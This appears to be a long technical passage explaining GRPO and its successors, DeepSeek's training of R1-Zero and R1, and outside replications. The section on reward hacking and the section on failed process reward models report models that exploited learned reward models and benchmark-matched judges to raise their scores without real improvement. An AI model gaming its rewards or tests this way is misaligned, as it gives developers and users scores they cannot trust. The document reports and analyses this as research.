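The value model also requires a lot of memory and compute, because it is usually about as large as the model being trained. For R1, that would have meant training a second network of several hundred billion parameters.

### How GRPO works

GRPO has no value model. Its baseline is the average reward of other answers to the same question. The current model, which becomes $\pi_{\text{old}}$, writes a group of $G$ answers $o_1, \dots, o_G$ to a question. A program or a learned judge gives each one a reward $r_i$. The algorithm subtracts the group's mean reward and divides by the group's standard deviation, which measures how much the rewards differ:

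$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

Every token in answer $i$ gets the same advantage $A_i$. The algorithm then adjusts the weights to increase the following quantity, which DeepSeek introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024):

$$J = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{J_1 + \dots + J_G}{G}\right], \qquad J_i = \frac{1}{|o_i|}\sum_{t}\Big\{\min\big(w_{i,t}A_i,\ \text{clip}(w_{i,t},1-\varepsilon,1+\varepsilon)A_i\big) - \beta D_{i,t}\Big\}$$

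Here $J_i$ is the contribution of answer $i$, $|o_i|$ is the number of tokens in that answer, and $w_{i,t}$ is PPO's ratio for its token $t$. The last term is a penalty for drifting away from a reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, which is an earlier copy of the model. The coefficient $\beta$ sets its strength, and

$$D_{i,t} = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}}{\pi_\theta} - \log\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}}{\pi_\theta} - 1$$

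where both probabilities are for that token. $D$ is zero when the two models agree. If the trained model gives a token twice the reference model's probability, $D$ is 0.19.

PPO normally subtracts its drift penalty from the reward at every token, so the penalty adds up over a long answer. DeepSeek thought this might keep answers from getting longer, and GRPO avoids it by keeping the penalty out of the reward. For R1, DeepSeek also weakened the penalty, setting $\beta$ to 0.001 compared with 0.04 for DeepSeekMath, and replaced the reference model with the latest model every 400 steps.

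GRPO does not require a verifiable reward. DeepSeek first used it with a learned reward model to train a 7-billion-parameter model, whose score on MATH, a set of competition problems, rose from 46.8% to 51.7%. In that run, it sampled 64 answers per question and made only one update per batch, so the ratios were always 1 and clipping had no effect. For R1, DeepSeek generated 8,192 answers at a time, 16 for each question, and made 16 updates from them, so by the last update the answers came from a model 15 updates old.

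### Two versions of the formula

The formula in *DeepSeek-R1* is shorter. It has no sum over tokens and no division by length, and it uses the probability of the whole answer:

$$J = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G}\Big(\min\big(W_i A_i,\ \text{clip}(W_i,1-\varepsilon,1+\varepsilon)A_i\big) - \beta D_i\Big)\right], \qquad W_i = \frac{\pi_\theta(o_i \mid q)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(o_i \mid q)}$$

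The printed formula would be hard to use if taken literally, because the probability of an answer is the product of its tokens' probabilities. If each of 1,000 tokens becomes 1% more likely, every token's ratio is 1.01, but the ratio for the whole answer is about 21,000. DeepSeek warns that a low clipping limit cuts off the gradient for many tokens. This suggests that its program works token by token and that the printed formula is shorthand, though outsiders can't be certain without the training code.

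DeepSeek also set the clipping parameter $\varepsilon$ to 10 in R1's first RL stage, compared with the usual 0.2. A token can then become 11 times more likely before clipping has any effect, rather than 1.2 times. The lower limit becomes −9, which has no effect because a ratio of probabilities can't be negative. DeepSeek says that low values of $\varepsilon$ made the model worse and high values could make training unstable.

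### An example with 16 answers

Suppose the model answers a question 16 times and gets it right 4 times, with a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is $\sqrt{0.25 \times 0.75} = 0.433$. Each right answer has an advantage of $0.75/0.433 = 1.73$, and each wrong one has an advantage of $-0.25/0.433 = -0.58$. R1-Zero also received a reward for using the required format, but if all 16 answers use it, subtracting the mean cancels that reward.

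Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, work out how strongly a whole group moves the model. If $k$ of the $G$ answers are right, the first update from the group is

$$g = \sigma\,(\bar{s}_+ - \bar{s}_-), \qquad \sigma = \frac{\sqrt{k(G-k)}}{G}$$

where $\bar{s}_+$ and $\bar{s}_-$ are the average directions in weight space that would make the right and the wrong answers more likely. The standard deviation $\sigma$ therefore sets the strength of the update. Without the division by the standard deviation, the strength would be $\sigma^2$.

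| Right answers out of 16 | Advantage if right | Advantage if wrong | Strength with division | Strength without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | +3.87 | −0.26 | 0.24 | 0.06 |
| 4 | +1.73 | −0.58 | 0.43 | 0.19 |
| 8 | +1.00 | −1.00 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 15 | +0.26 | −3.87 | 0.24 | 0.06 |
| 16 | 0 | – | 0 | 0 |

When all the answers are right or all are wrong, the model learns nothing. This is common on hard questions. If the model solves a question 5% of the time, all 16 answers will be wrong in 44% of groups. Larger groups help, but they take more compute. Bay and Yearick calculate that a question the model solves 5% of the time needs 69 answers to provide 95% of the signal of a very large group, while one it solves half the time needs 11.

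### The two divisions and Dr. GRPO

*Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) showed that GRPO distorts what the model learns when it divides by response length and by the standard deviation of the rewards.

Suppose two of the 12 wrong answers in the example have 500 and 10,000 tokens. Both have an advantage of −0.58, but GRPO divides it by the answer's length, so the penalty per token is 20 times smaller for the long answer. Training therefore discourages long wrong answers less than short ones, while among right answers it favours short ones. Over many updates, wrong answers can grow needlessly longer.

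Liu and colleagues' fix, Dr. GRPO ("GRPO done right"), removes both divisions. The advantage becomes $r_i - \text{mean}(r)$, and a constant replaces the answer's length as the divisor. When they compared the two algorithms on a 1.5-billion-parameter model, answers under GRPO kept getting longer even after the rewards had nearly stopped improving. Dr. GRPO largely prevented this and made wrong answers much shorter on the test questions, without reducing accuracy.

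The formula's division by length may have caused some of the growth in R1-Zero's answers. Many readers of DeepSeek's report took that growth as a sign that the model was learning to reason. The formula may not explain all of it, because answers also grew at first under Dr. GRPO, and Liu and colleagues did not retrain R1-Zero. They also found the same division in five public PPO programs, so longer answers in a PPO replication aren't clear evidence of better reasoning either.

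The case against dividing by the standard deviation is weaker. The division raises the weight of a question with one right answer out of 16 from 23% to 48% of that of an evenly split question, but the table shows that evenly split questions still move the model most. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to RL for language models, warns that the division gives the greatest weight to questions whose outcome is almost decided. This is true of individual answers, since a single right answer out of 16 gets an advantage of +3.87, but not of whole questions, because only one answer gets that advantage.

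A developer may well want this extra emphasis on hard questions. In a simulation by Bay and Yearick with 6,000 artificial questions, GRPO improved on the hardest ones while Dr. GRPO stalled. Each simulated question had only one adjustable number, though, so the result is limited evidence of how a language model applies what it learns from one question to another.

Neither version gives a perfect baseline. *Your Group-Relative Advantage Is Biased* (2026) proves that a bias remains because only groups with mixed results contribute to training. For the question with a 5% success rate, the average share of right answers in those groups is about 9%, so the baseline is too high and a rare right answer gets too little credit. Dividing by the standard deviation changes the size of the advantage but doesn't remove this bias.

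Dr. GRPO computes nearly the same advantage as an older method, REINFORCE leave-one-out (RLOO), which compares each answer with the average of the others. The survey *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) shows that the two advantages differ only by a factor of $G/(G-1)$, or 16/15 in the example. Liu and colleagues cite a 2019 paper for the leave-one-out idea, so GRPO's baseline was not new.

### DAPO

In March 2025, Yu, Zhang and colleagues at ByteDance and Tsinghua University published *DAPO*, the most detailed public attempt to find out what plain GRPO lacked. They started from Alibaba's base model Qwen2.5-32B. DeepSeek had reported 47% on AIME 2024 after running its own RL on the same model. Yu and colleagues reached only 30% with plain GRPO, and they suspected that DeepSeek had left important details out of its report.

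They dropped the drift penalty, reasoning that a model has to move far from its starting point to learn long reasoning, and made four other changes:

- **A higher upper clipping limit.** At $\varepsilon = 0.2$, a token with a probability of 1% can rise only to 1.2% before clipping stops it, while a token at 90% can rise all the way to 100%. Unusual but useful steps are therefore hard to reinforce, and the model's answers soon become nearly identical. DAPO raises the upper limit to 0.28 and leaves the lower one at 0.2.
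- **Dynamic sampling.** The program discards groups in which all answers are right or all are wrong, and keeps generating until the batch contains only mixed groups.
- **Equal weight for every token.** The program divides by the total number of tokens in the group, not by the length of each answer. This addresses the same length bias as Dr. GRPO.
- **Gentler treatment of overlong answers.** Plain GRPO gave the lowest reward to any answer that the program had cut off at the length limit, even if the reasoning was sound. Yu and colleagues first excluded these answers from the update, then added a penalty that grows from 0 at 16,384 tokens to −1 at 20,480.

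They added the changes one after another and measured the AIME score each time, averaging 32 attempts at each problem.

| Version | AIME 2024 (%) |
|---|---|
| Plain GRPO | 30 |
| + excluding cut-off answers | 36 |
| + higher upper limit | 38 |
| + gradual length penalty | 41 |
| + equal weight for every token | 42 |
| + dynamic sampling (full DAPO) | 50 |
| DeepSeek's run on the same base model | 47 |

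Dynamic sampling and the exclusion of cut-off answers seem to matter most. The smaller gains are less certain, because AIME 2024 has only 30 problems and a rise of one or two points amounts to less than one problem. A change added late might also have helped more or less if it had come first.

DAPO reached its score in half as many training steps as DeepSeek. Dynamic sampling generates more answers per step, but Yu and colleagues say this hardly changed the total training time, because most of the generation time is spent waiting for the longest answers.

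They also published their code and 17,000 mathematics questions. They had used a language model to rewrite questions so that each answer was a whole number, which a simple program can check without misreading a formula. For example, if the original answer was $11 - 2\sqrt{6}$, the new question asked for the sum of 11, 2 and 6.

DeepSeek later disclosed its own clipping limit, which departed from the usual 0.2 in the same direction as DAPO's but went much further. Outsiders who used 0.2 in early 2025 may have lacked a setting that DeepSeek considered crucial, though the ByteDance results suggest that it explained only a small part of the gap.

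### GSPO and the variants of 2026

GRPO has a different problem with large mixture-of-experts models. A small change in the weights can make the router send a token to different experts, and the token's probability may then jump. In *Group Sequence Policy Optimization*, Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2025) found that about 10% of the experts processing the same answer changed after each update to a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model. The token ratios then fluctuated so much that training could collapse. After a collapse, going back to an earlier copy of the model and changing the settings did not rescue the run.

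The Qwen team had dealt with this by recording which experts the old model used and making the new model use the same ones when computing the ratios. That took extra memory and communication. Its new algorithm, GSPO, uses one ratio for the whole answer and takes a root to correct for length:

$$s_i = \left(\frac{\pi_\theta(o_i \mid q)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(o_i \mid q)}\right)^{1/|o_i|}$$

If 1,000 tokens each become 1% more likely, $s_i$ is 1.01 rather than about 21,000. Jumps in the probabilities of individual tokens largely average out. GSPO then clips whole answers, with limits of 0.9997 and 1.0004. It discarded roughly 100 times as many tokens as GRPO, but the model still learned more from the same amount of computation.

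Zheng and colleagues tuned GRPO's limits for the comparison and let it use the recorded experts, which makes the result more convincing. However, they tested only one model, and they invented the competing algorithm. DeepSeek had trained the much larger R1 with GRPO, so the instability could be overcome, although *DeepSeek-R1* credits one of its main contributors with work on keeping RL stable in mixture-of-experts models.

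Alibaba used GSPO for its Qwen3 models, and other teams have since adopted it. *ACLArena* (2026) uses it at every stage of training AI agents, and *InternReviewer & InternAdvocate* (2026) chose it over GRPO because of the problem with experts. According to *HISPO* (2026), GSPO's weakness is that it treats a whole reasoning trace as one unit and cannot distinguish its parts.

CISPO, another common variant, keeps a separate ratio for each token. In PPO and GRPO, a token whose ratio passes the limit can drop out of the update. CISPO instead caps the token's weight, so the model still learns from it (*DISPO*, 2026). *DISPO* argues that CISPO should not use the same limits for right and wrong answers, and attributes some of CISPO's instability to these shared limits. SAPO reduces the influence of large ratios gradually instead of cutting them off (*Soft Sequence Policy Optimization*, 2026).

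GRPO is still widely used. In July 2026 Bay and Yearick called it the workhorse of current reasoning training, and in September *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents* (2026) used it to train a 0.8-billion-parameter model to work with a search tool. Nearly all the newer variants keep its central idea of comparing answers within a group.

### How much R1 depended on GRPO

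DeepSeek compared PPO and GRPO on MATH, using a mixture-of-experts model with 16 billion parameters, of which 2.4 billion are active for each token. PPO did much worse than GRPO with $\lambda$ at 0.95 but nearly matched it with $\lambda$ at 1. Poor predictions from the value model could explain the difference, because the real reward reaches every token at full strength when $\lambda$ is 1. A developer who tried PPO only at the default of 0.95 could easily have concluded that it didn't work for reasoning.

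Outside results support the same conclusion. *Open-Reasoner-Zero* (2025) used ordinary PPO with $\lambda = 1$, simple rule-based rewards and no drift penalty on the same 32-billion-parameter base model as DAPO. It beat DeepSeek's run on AIME 2024 and two other tests with a tenth of the training steps. *Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought* (2026) trained a 3-billion-parameter model on Countdown, a number puzzle, and got an average reward of 0.575 with GRPO and 0.567 with PPO.

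GRPO was probably not the source of R1's ability to reason, which DeepSeek credits to hard questions, a reliable way of checking answers and enough computation, on top of what the base model could already do. The algorithm had also been public for 11 months when R1 came out, so a rival trying to copy R1 did not need the R1 report to learn about it.

GRPO's main advantage is practical. It has no $\lambda$ to tune, and according to *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents*, removing the value model roughly halves the memory and computation that training needs. DeepSeek could have afforded to keep the value model, since doubling the $294,000 it spent on R1-Zero and R1 would have added only about 5% of V3's cost. But a university group with a few GPUs may not have room for a second network, and so may be unable to run the experiment with a value model.

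These comparisons used models of 3 to 32 billion parameters, so they don't show whether PPO would have worked as well on V3's base model. There, the value model would have been far larger and the answers much longer than in DeepSeek's small test.

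## How R1-Zero and R1 were trained

DeepSeek trained two reasoning models from the V3 base model, R1-Zero as an experiment and R1 as the product. It trained R1-Zero with GRPO on questions whose answers a program could check, without example solutions to imitate. It trained R1 in four stages and made the training examples for the first stage largely from R1-Zero's answers.

### R1-Zero's prompt and rewards

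DeepSeek put each question into a short template that made an answer the natural continuation for a base model. The template describes a conversation in which a user asks a question and an assistant thinks it through before replying, with the reasoning between one pair of tags and the answer between another. According to *DeepSeek-R1*, the template gives no advice on how to reason, such as to check its work, because the researchers wanted to see what RL would produce without it.

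The reward had two parts with equal weight. The accuracy reward depended on whether the final answer was correct. In mathematics, the model had to put this answer in a box so that a program could find it. The format reward depended on whether the model put its reasoning inside the required tags.

DeepSeek did not use learned reward models to score R1-Zero's whole answers or individual steps. It expected reward hacking over such a long training run, and retraining the reward models would have taken more computing power and complicated the process.

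Neither rule checks whether the reasoning is sound. If the model reaches the right number through two errors that cancel out, it gets the full reward. This matters most for the science questions, which are all multiple choice with four to eight options. A blind guess is right 13 to 25% of the time, and when it is, GRPO reinforces the reasoning that came before it.

### What changed over 10,400 steps

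DeepSeek trained R1-Zero for 10,400 steps with a learning rate of $3 \times 10^{-6}$. The model generated 16 answers to each of 32 questions per step, or about 5.3 million answers in total. DeepSeek limited each answer to 32,768 tokens until step 8,200 and to 65,536 after that.

In each training cycle, the GPUs first generated a large batch of answers, using V3's multi-token prediction to finish the longest ones sooner. Other programs checked answers while generation continued, because running code against tests is slow. The system then removed the generating copy of the model from GPU memory to make room for the training copy.

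The model's single-try score on AIME 2024 rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. With a majority vote over 64 answers, it reached 86.7%. DeepSeek also tracked accuracy on MATH, whose problems are rated from 1 to 5 in difficulty. Accuracy on the three easiest levels soon reached 90 to 95% and stayed there, while accuracy on the hardest level rose from about 55% to 90% over the whole run.

The January 2025 report gave R1-Zero's AIME score as 71.0%, and the later version gives 77.9%. The score on GPQA Diamond, a set of very difficult science questions, also rose, from 73.3% to 75.8%. The extra training after step 8,200 could explain this, since scores and answer length both jumped when DeepSeek raised the limit. But the scores on 500 MATH problems and two programming tests are identical in both versions. DeepSeek doesn't explain the difference, though it may have retested the final model on only some of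 the benchmarks.

Answers grew from hundreds of tokens to thousands during training. DeepSeek presented this as the model learning to use more thinking time, although GRPO's division by answer length may explain part of the growth.

The best-known example from the run is what DeepSeek called an "aha moment". An intermediate version of R1-Zero was solving the equation

$$\sqrt{a - \sqrt{a + x}} = x$$

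The model squared both sides twice, reached a fourth-degree equation, and wrote, "Wait, wait. Wait. That's an aha moment I can flag here." It went back to the beginning to check its steps. Nobody had given it an example of this behaviour in RL training, and the reward did not require it. The published excerpt ends just after the model repeats its first step, so it shows the model starting again but not finding an error or a better method.

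DeepSeek also counted ten words that often appear when a model rechecks its work, such as "wait", "mistake" and "verify". They became five to seven times as common during training. "Wait" was almost absent at first, appeared occasionally between steps 4,000 and 7,000, and increased sharply after step 8,000, at about the time DeepSeek doubled the length limit. Longer answers contain more of every word, and the paper doesn't make clear whether the counts are adjusted for length. The counts are therefore weak evidence that the model learned a new kind of reflection at that point.

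R1-Zero was a poor product because its reasoning was hard to read and often switched between languages within one answer. It was also bad at following instructions. On IFEval, which tests whether a model meets requirements such as a maximum number of sentences, R1-Zero scored 46.6% and V3 scored 86.1%. On Aider Polyglot, which tests editing code in several programming languages, R1-Zero scored 12.2% and V3 scored 49.6%.

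### The four stages of R1

DeepSeek tested the model after each stage of R1's training and called the three intermediate versions Dev1, Dev2 and Dev3. In the table below, the LiveCodeBench column covers the hardest problems in a collection from recent programming contests. In AlpacaEval 2.0, an AI judge compares the model's answers to everyday requests with another model's answers. All scores are percentages.

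| Version | Latest stage | AIME 2024 | LiveCodeBench, hard | IFEval | AlpacaEval 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero | RL on the base model | 77.9 | 17.1 | 46.6 | 24.7 |
| Dev1 | Fine-tuning on cold-start examples | 59.0 | 23.2 | 71.7 | 50.1 |
| Dev2 | First RL stage | 74.0 | 30.4 | 72.0 | 55.8 |
| Dev3 | Fine-tuning on 800,000 examples | 78.1 | 33.2 | 78.1 | 62.1 |
| R1 | Second RL stage | 79.8 | 34.4 | 83.3 | 87.6 |

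**Cold start.** DeepSeek fine-tuned the V3 base model on a few thousand long reasoning traces so that it would already write readably when RL began. To produce the traces, DeepSeek had R1-Zero answer each question several times and kept the traces that were readable and ended in the right answer. Human annotators rewrote some of these in a conversational tone. A language model then used those rewrites as examples to rewrite many more, and people checked the results. V3 translated mixed-language traces into the language of the question and added a short solution for the user.

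The motive was mainly commercial. DeepSeek says users prefer reasoning in the first person, so R1 tends to write "I" where R1-Zero wrote "we" or used no pronoun. The company acknowledges that this style may lead users to trust the model too much, and says the vivid reasoning patterns "primarily reflect DeepSeek-engineered heuristics". People and V3 shaped much of the tone of R1's traces, which matters to anyone reading them for signs of how the model works.

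This stage greatly improved instruction following but lowered the AIME score by 19 points. DeepSeek attributes the drop to the small number of examples. Scores on hard programming problems rose, so the stage did not weaken reasoning in general.

In the first RL stage, DeepSeek repeated the R1-Zero procedure on Dev1, and the AIME score recovered to 74.0%. To stop the model from mixing languages, DeepSeek added a reward equal to the share of words in the trace that were in the target language.

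Because DeepSeek added this reward to the one for accuracy, a wrong answer in one language can't score higher than a right answer in several, if both use the correct format. But GRPO can still give language a lot of influence. Suppose all 16 answers to a question are right, and half of them have 5% of their words in another language. GRPO divides by the standard deviation, which turns this small difference into advantages of +1 and −1, as large as those on a question the model got right half the time.

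DeepSeek tested the language reward on one of its 7-billion-parameter models. Without the reward, the model mixed languages more and more as training went on. With it, the language stayed consistent, mathematics scores hardly changed, and programming scores fell slightly. DeepSeek accepted this loss to make the output more readable.

**Fine-tuning on 800,000 examples.** DeepSeek next had Dev2 answer a large set of questions several times each and kept only the right answers, a method called rejection sampling. When a simple program could not reliably compare an answer with the reference answer, DeepSeek used V3 to judge whether they agreed. It also removed traces with mixed languages, long paragraphs or blocks of code. About 600,000 examples remained, nearly all in mathematics and programming. DeepSeek then added about 200,000 examples of writing, factual questions, translation and other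 general tasks, many of them from V3's own fine-tuning data.

DeepSeek then went back to the V3 base model and fine-tuned it on this collection, so none of the weight changes from the first RL stage remain in R1. What the model learned in that stage reached R1 only through the text it generated. A survey, *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), describes this fine-tuning as continuing from the RL checkpoint, but both versions of DeepSeek's paper contradict this.

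Imitation alone was enough to transfer the reasoning ability to Dev3, which had no RL of its own but scored 78.1% on AIME, four points more than the model whose answers it was trained on. The Aider Polyglot score rose from 25.6% to 44.8%, which DeepSeek attributes partly to the software engineering examples in the new data.

**Second RL stage.** The final stage ran for 1,700 steps. DeepSeek lowered the sampling temperature, which controls how random the choice of each token is, from 1 to 0.7 because higher values produced incoherent text at this stage. It kept the rule-based rewards for reasoning questions. For general requests, where no program can check the answer, it used two learned reward models, one for helpfulness and one for harmlessness. DeepSeek applied the helpfulness model only to the final reply, to reduce interference with the reasoning, and applied the harmlessness model to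 both the reasoning and the reply.

### Reward hacking in the last stage

DeepSeek used the general requests and learned rewards only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps. In a longer test, training kept raising the score from the helpfulness reward model but made the model worse at solving problems, as measured by its results on Codeforces, a programming contest site.

The 400 steps probably account for most of the rise on AlpacaEval 2.0, from 62.1% to 87.6%. On ArenaHard, a similar test, the score rose from 75.6% to 92.3%. Part of these gains may come from the way DeepSeek trained its helpfulness reward model. DeepSeek had V3 compare pairs of answers, using the prompt format that ArenaHard gives its AI judge, and trained the reward model on the results. A model that learns to score well with such a judge should do well on ArenaHard even if people see less improvement.

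Human votes suggest the improvement was at least partly real. On Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare two anonymous models, R1 tied for first place with o1 and a Google model on 24 January 2025 in a ranking that corrects for the length and formatting of answers.

### What DeepSeek tried without success

DeepSeek reports that two methods failed but cautions that they might work for others. Researchers had tried both earlier to improve reasoning.

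A process reward model is trained to score each step of a solution. DeepSeek found it hard to define a step in general reasoning. Checking whether a step was correct was also hard, because language models were unreliable at it and people could not label enough examples. The model being trained then learned to exploit the reward model. Process rewards helped choose the best of several finished answers, but their benefit in RL didn't justify the extra computation.

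DeepSeek's other failure was with Monte Carlo tree search, the method behind AlphaGo, which beat leading players of the board game Go. The method explores many possible next steps, using a value model to estimate how promising each position is. DeepSeek had the language model mark the steps of its solutions, searched for combinations that led to right answers, and trained both the language model and the value model on the results. But there are far more ways to continue a text than there are moves in a board game. When DeepSeek limited the number of branches, the search got stuck on mediocre solutions. The value model was also difficult to train well, as it had been for PPO.

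DeepSeek first tried RL on two small base models, a 7-billion-parameter model and a 16-billion-parameter mixture of experts, but neither made meaningful progress on AIME. Their answers became repetitive as they grew longer. RL worked on models of 32, 230 and 671 billion parameters, and DeepSeek concluded that the method needs a capable base model.

Another experiment in the same paper suggests size isn't the only thing that matters. DeepSeek ran RL on Qwen2-Math-7B, a small Alibaba mathematics model, and it reached 22.3% on AIME 2024, compared with 7.9% for Alibaba's own instruction-trained version. DeepSeek chose this model because Alibaba released it in August 2024, before o1, so its pretraining text could not have included o1's answers.

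These reports of failure helped other developers choose which methods to try, which benchmark scores could not do. OpenAI's account of o1 had left both ideas open, and testing either at scale is expensive. After January 2025, a team with limited computing power had good reason to try simple rewards for final answers first.

### R1's scores, then and now

The table compares R1 with V3, which has the same base model but much less training in reasoning, and with the December 2024 version of o1. SWE-bench Verified consists of real software bugs to fix, and SimpleQA consists of short factual questions. The scores are percentages, except for the Codeforces ratings.

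| Test | V3 | R1 | o1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 39.2 | 79.8 | 79.2 |
| GPQA Diamond | 59.1 | 71.5 | 75.7 |
| Codeforces rating | 1134 | 2029 | 2061 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 42.0 | 49.2 | 48.9 |
| Aider Polyglot | 49.6 | 53.3 | 61.7 |
| SimpleQA | 24.9 | 30.1 | 47.0 |

R1 equalled o1 in contest mathematics and came close in contest programming, two areas where DeepSeek had many questions with checkable answers. It was well behind o1 on factual knowledge and on the Aider coding benchmark. DeepSeek says it had very little RL data for software engineering. The comparison is approximate because o1 was hard to access from mainland China, so DeepSeek took its scores from published reports.

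R1's training also had some drawbacks. R1-Zero scored 75.8% on GPQA Diamond, higher than R1, and 88.1% on a Chinese mathematics olympiad, where R1 scored 78.8%. On a Chinese test of factual knowledge, R1 scored 63.7%, below V3's 68.0%, mainly because it refused some questions after its safety training. DeepSeek estimates that R1 would have scored over 70% without that training.

AIME 2024 took place before DeepSeek finished collecting V3's pretraining text, so that text might have included the problems or discussions of them. DeepSeek removed any text that shared ten consecutive words or symbols with a test question or its solution, including about six million texts in mathematics alone, but it acknowledges that this filter can't catch paraphrases. AIME 2025 provides better evidence because it was held after R1's release. R1 scored 75% on it, and o1 scored 80%. Memorization may therefore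 explain some of R1's score on the 2024 contest, but clearly not most of it.

R1 generated a lot of text to get these results. On 366 problems from 2024 mathematics contests, it solved 61.8% and used an average of 8,793 tokens of reasoning per problem. GPT-4o solved 24.7% with an average of 711 tokens.

As of December 2026, these scores are outdated. The leading models, including several with open weights, solve AIME-level problems almost without error, and developers compare them on research mathematics and on software projects that would take a skilled person a day or more. DeepSeek has moved on to V4. R1 now matters for its training method, which other teams can apply to much better base models than V3.

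### How reproducible the account is

The first version of the paper described the stages correctly but left out much of what another team would need. In April 2025, *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025), an outside study of R1's reasoning, could say only that the training data for R1-Zero came from "unknown sources". The expanded version added:

- most of R1-Zero's settings, including the number of steps and the length limits;
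- the number and types of RL questions, and a breakdown of the 800,000 fine-tuning examples;
- the method for making the cold-start examples, with several of the prompts;
- the training of the reward models, and the evidence of reward hacking;
- the scores of the three intermediate versions;
- the cost of training, the comparison with PPO, and a long report on safety tests.

Peer review for *Nature* contributed to the changes. According to Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*, DeepSeek responded to reviewers by clarifying technical details, including the kinds of training data, and by describing the model in less human terms. Lewis Tunstall of Hugging Face, one of the reviewers, told the magazine that without such disclosure it is very hard to judge whether a system poses risks. Science News' *A look under the hood of DeepSeek’s AI models* quoted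 another reviewer, the computer scientist Subbarao Kambhampati, as saying that DeepSeek "basically showed its hand", though he thought it too early to draw conclusions about what happens inside the models.

*Why Did I Criticize That AI Paper*, by a researcher who also published a formal critique, says the main text of the R1 paper describes the training data in a single sentence. The supplement gives much more detail, but the criticism is partly fair because the supplement is vague about where most of the questions came from. The R1 paper says the fine-tuning and RL data will be published, but has "xxx" where the address should be. The reviewers received the data as an attachment. The paper also omits the length of R1's first RL stage and gives the number of cold-start examples only as "thousands".

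Some of the published figures can be checked against each other. The five categories of fine-tuning data add up to the stated total of 804,745 examples, and their average lengths give the stated overall average of 5,355 tokens. R1-Zero's training time of 198 hours is plausible. It allows 69 seconds per step, and even if answers averaged 10,000 tokens, each GPU would have had to handle only about 150 tokens per second.

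The number of RL questions doesn't fit. DeepSeek says that R1-Zero's 10,400 steps amounted to 1.6 epochs, or passes through the training questions. That implies

$$\frac{10{,}400 \times 32}{1.6} = 208{,}000\ \text{questions}$$

The supplement lists 26,000 questions in mathematics, 17,000 in programming, 22,000 in science and 15,000 in logic, a total of 80,000. Its text also mentions 8,000 bug-fixing problems, which may or may not be part of the 17,000. With 80,000 questions, the run would have made 4.2 passes through the set.

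DeepSeek may have trained R1-Zero on a larger collection than the one in the supplement. The same table includes general requests that only R1 used, so DeepSeek may have compiled it for R1. Alternatively, one of the figures could be wrong. Outsiders can't determine which explanation is right without the data or the training logs.

The gap probably matters little to a team that wants the method to work. ByteDance's researchers used only 17,000 mathematics questions to beat DeepSeek's result on a 32-billion-parameter model, so a large question set isn't essential at that size. The gap matters more to anyone trying to repeat the R1-Zero run exactly, because they would not know whether to collect 80,000 questions or 208,000.

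## How quickly others reproduced the reinforcement learning results

Four days after DeepSeek released R1, researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, had code with which a small model learned to check its own work on a number puzzle. Within about two months, teams at two Chinese companies had matched results DeepSeek reported for a 32-billion-parameter model. No outside team appears to have published a replication of the full training run on V3's 671-billion-parameter base model.

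The table shows days since R1's release on 20 January 2025. "Behaviour" means that the model began to reason at length and recheck its work. "Score" means that the team matched a benchmark result DeepSeek reported for one of its smaller models. "Further training" marks projects that started from a model that could already reason, so they don't test whether the recipe works from a base model.

| Day | Project | Starting model | Training questions and cost | AIME 2024 (%) | Released | Level |
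|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | TinyZero | Qwen2.5, 3B | Number puzzles, under $30 | – | Code | Behaviour |
| 5 | SimpleRL-Zero | Qwen2.5-Math, 7B | 8,000 | 33.3, up from 16.7 | Code | Behaviour |
| By 13 | Mini-R1 | Qwen2.5-Instruct, 3B | 50,000 number puzzles | – | Tutorial | Behaviour |
| 21 | DeepScaleR | R1-Distill-Qwen, 1.5B | 40,000, about $4,500 | 43.1, up from 28.8 | Code, data, weights, logs | Further training |
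| 29 | Open-Reasoner-Zero, first version | Qwen2.5, 32B | 57,000 | – | Code, data, weights | Score (GPQA Diamond) |
| 57 | DAPO | Qwen2.5, 32B | 17,000 | 50 | Code, data | Score |
| 70 | Open-Reasoner-Zero, second version | Qwen2.5, 32B | 129,000 | 48.1 | Code, data, weights | Score |
| About 100 | MiMo-7B-RL-Zero | Xiaomi's own, 7B | 130,000 | 56.4 | Weights | Score |
| 111 | INTELLECT-2 | QwQ, 32B | 285,000, on scattered GPUs | 78.8, up from 76.6 | Code, data, weights | Further training |

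### Number puzzles in the first week

In *TinyZero*, Pan, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained a 3-billion-parameter model on Countdown, a puzzle from a television game show in which players combine a few given numbers with basic arithmetic to reach a target. For example, if the numbers are 3, 7, 25 and 50 and the target is 122, one solution is 25 × 7 − 50 − 3. The reward depended on whether the model used the required format, used each number exactly once and reached the target.

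Countdown suits a cheap experiment because a program can generate as many puzzles as needed and check answers instantly. But the obvious way to solve a puzzle is to try a combination, see that it misses and try another. A model that learns to do this has learned a real skill, but that is weaker evidence of general reasoning than learning the same habit on varied mathematics problems would be.

Hugging Face put the cost at less than $30. The published code runs on two GPUs, so at $2 to $3 per GPU hour, $30 pays for five to eight hours of training. That is plausible for one successful run, but the figure presumably excludes earlier attempts.

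Jiayi Pan, who led the Berkeley work, described the result narrowly: "We reproduced DeepSeek R1-Zero in the CountDown game, and it just works." Press coverage made it sound larger. The Independent's *DeepSeek AI replicated for just $30 using Countdown game* compared the $30 with the "less than $6 million" that DeepSeek had spent. Nearly all of DeepSeek's money went on pretraining V3, a stage that the Berkeley team skipped by downloading a model from Alibaba. Epoch AI's *What went into training DeepSeek R1* says that public discussion often confuses pretraining with the reinforcement learning phase. By its figures, each trillion tokens of V3's pretraining took about 180,000 GPU hours, nearly twice as many as R1-Zero's whole reinforcement learning run.

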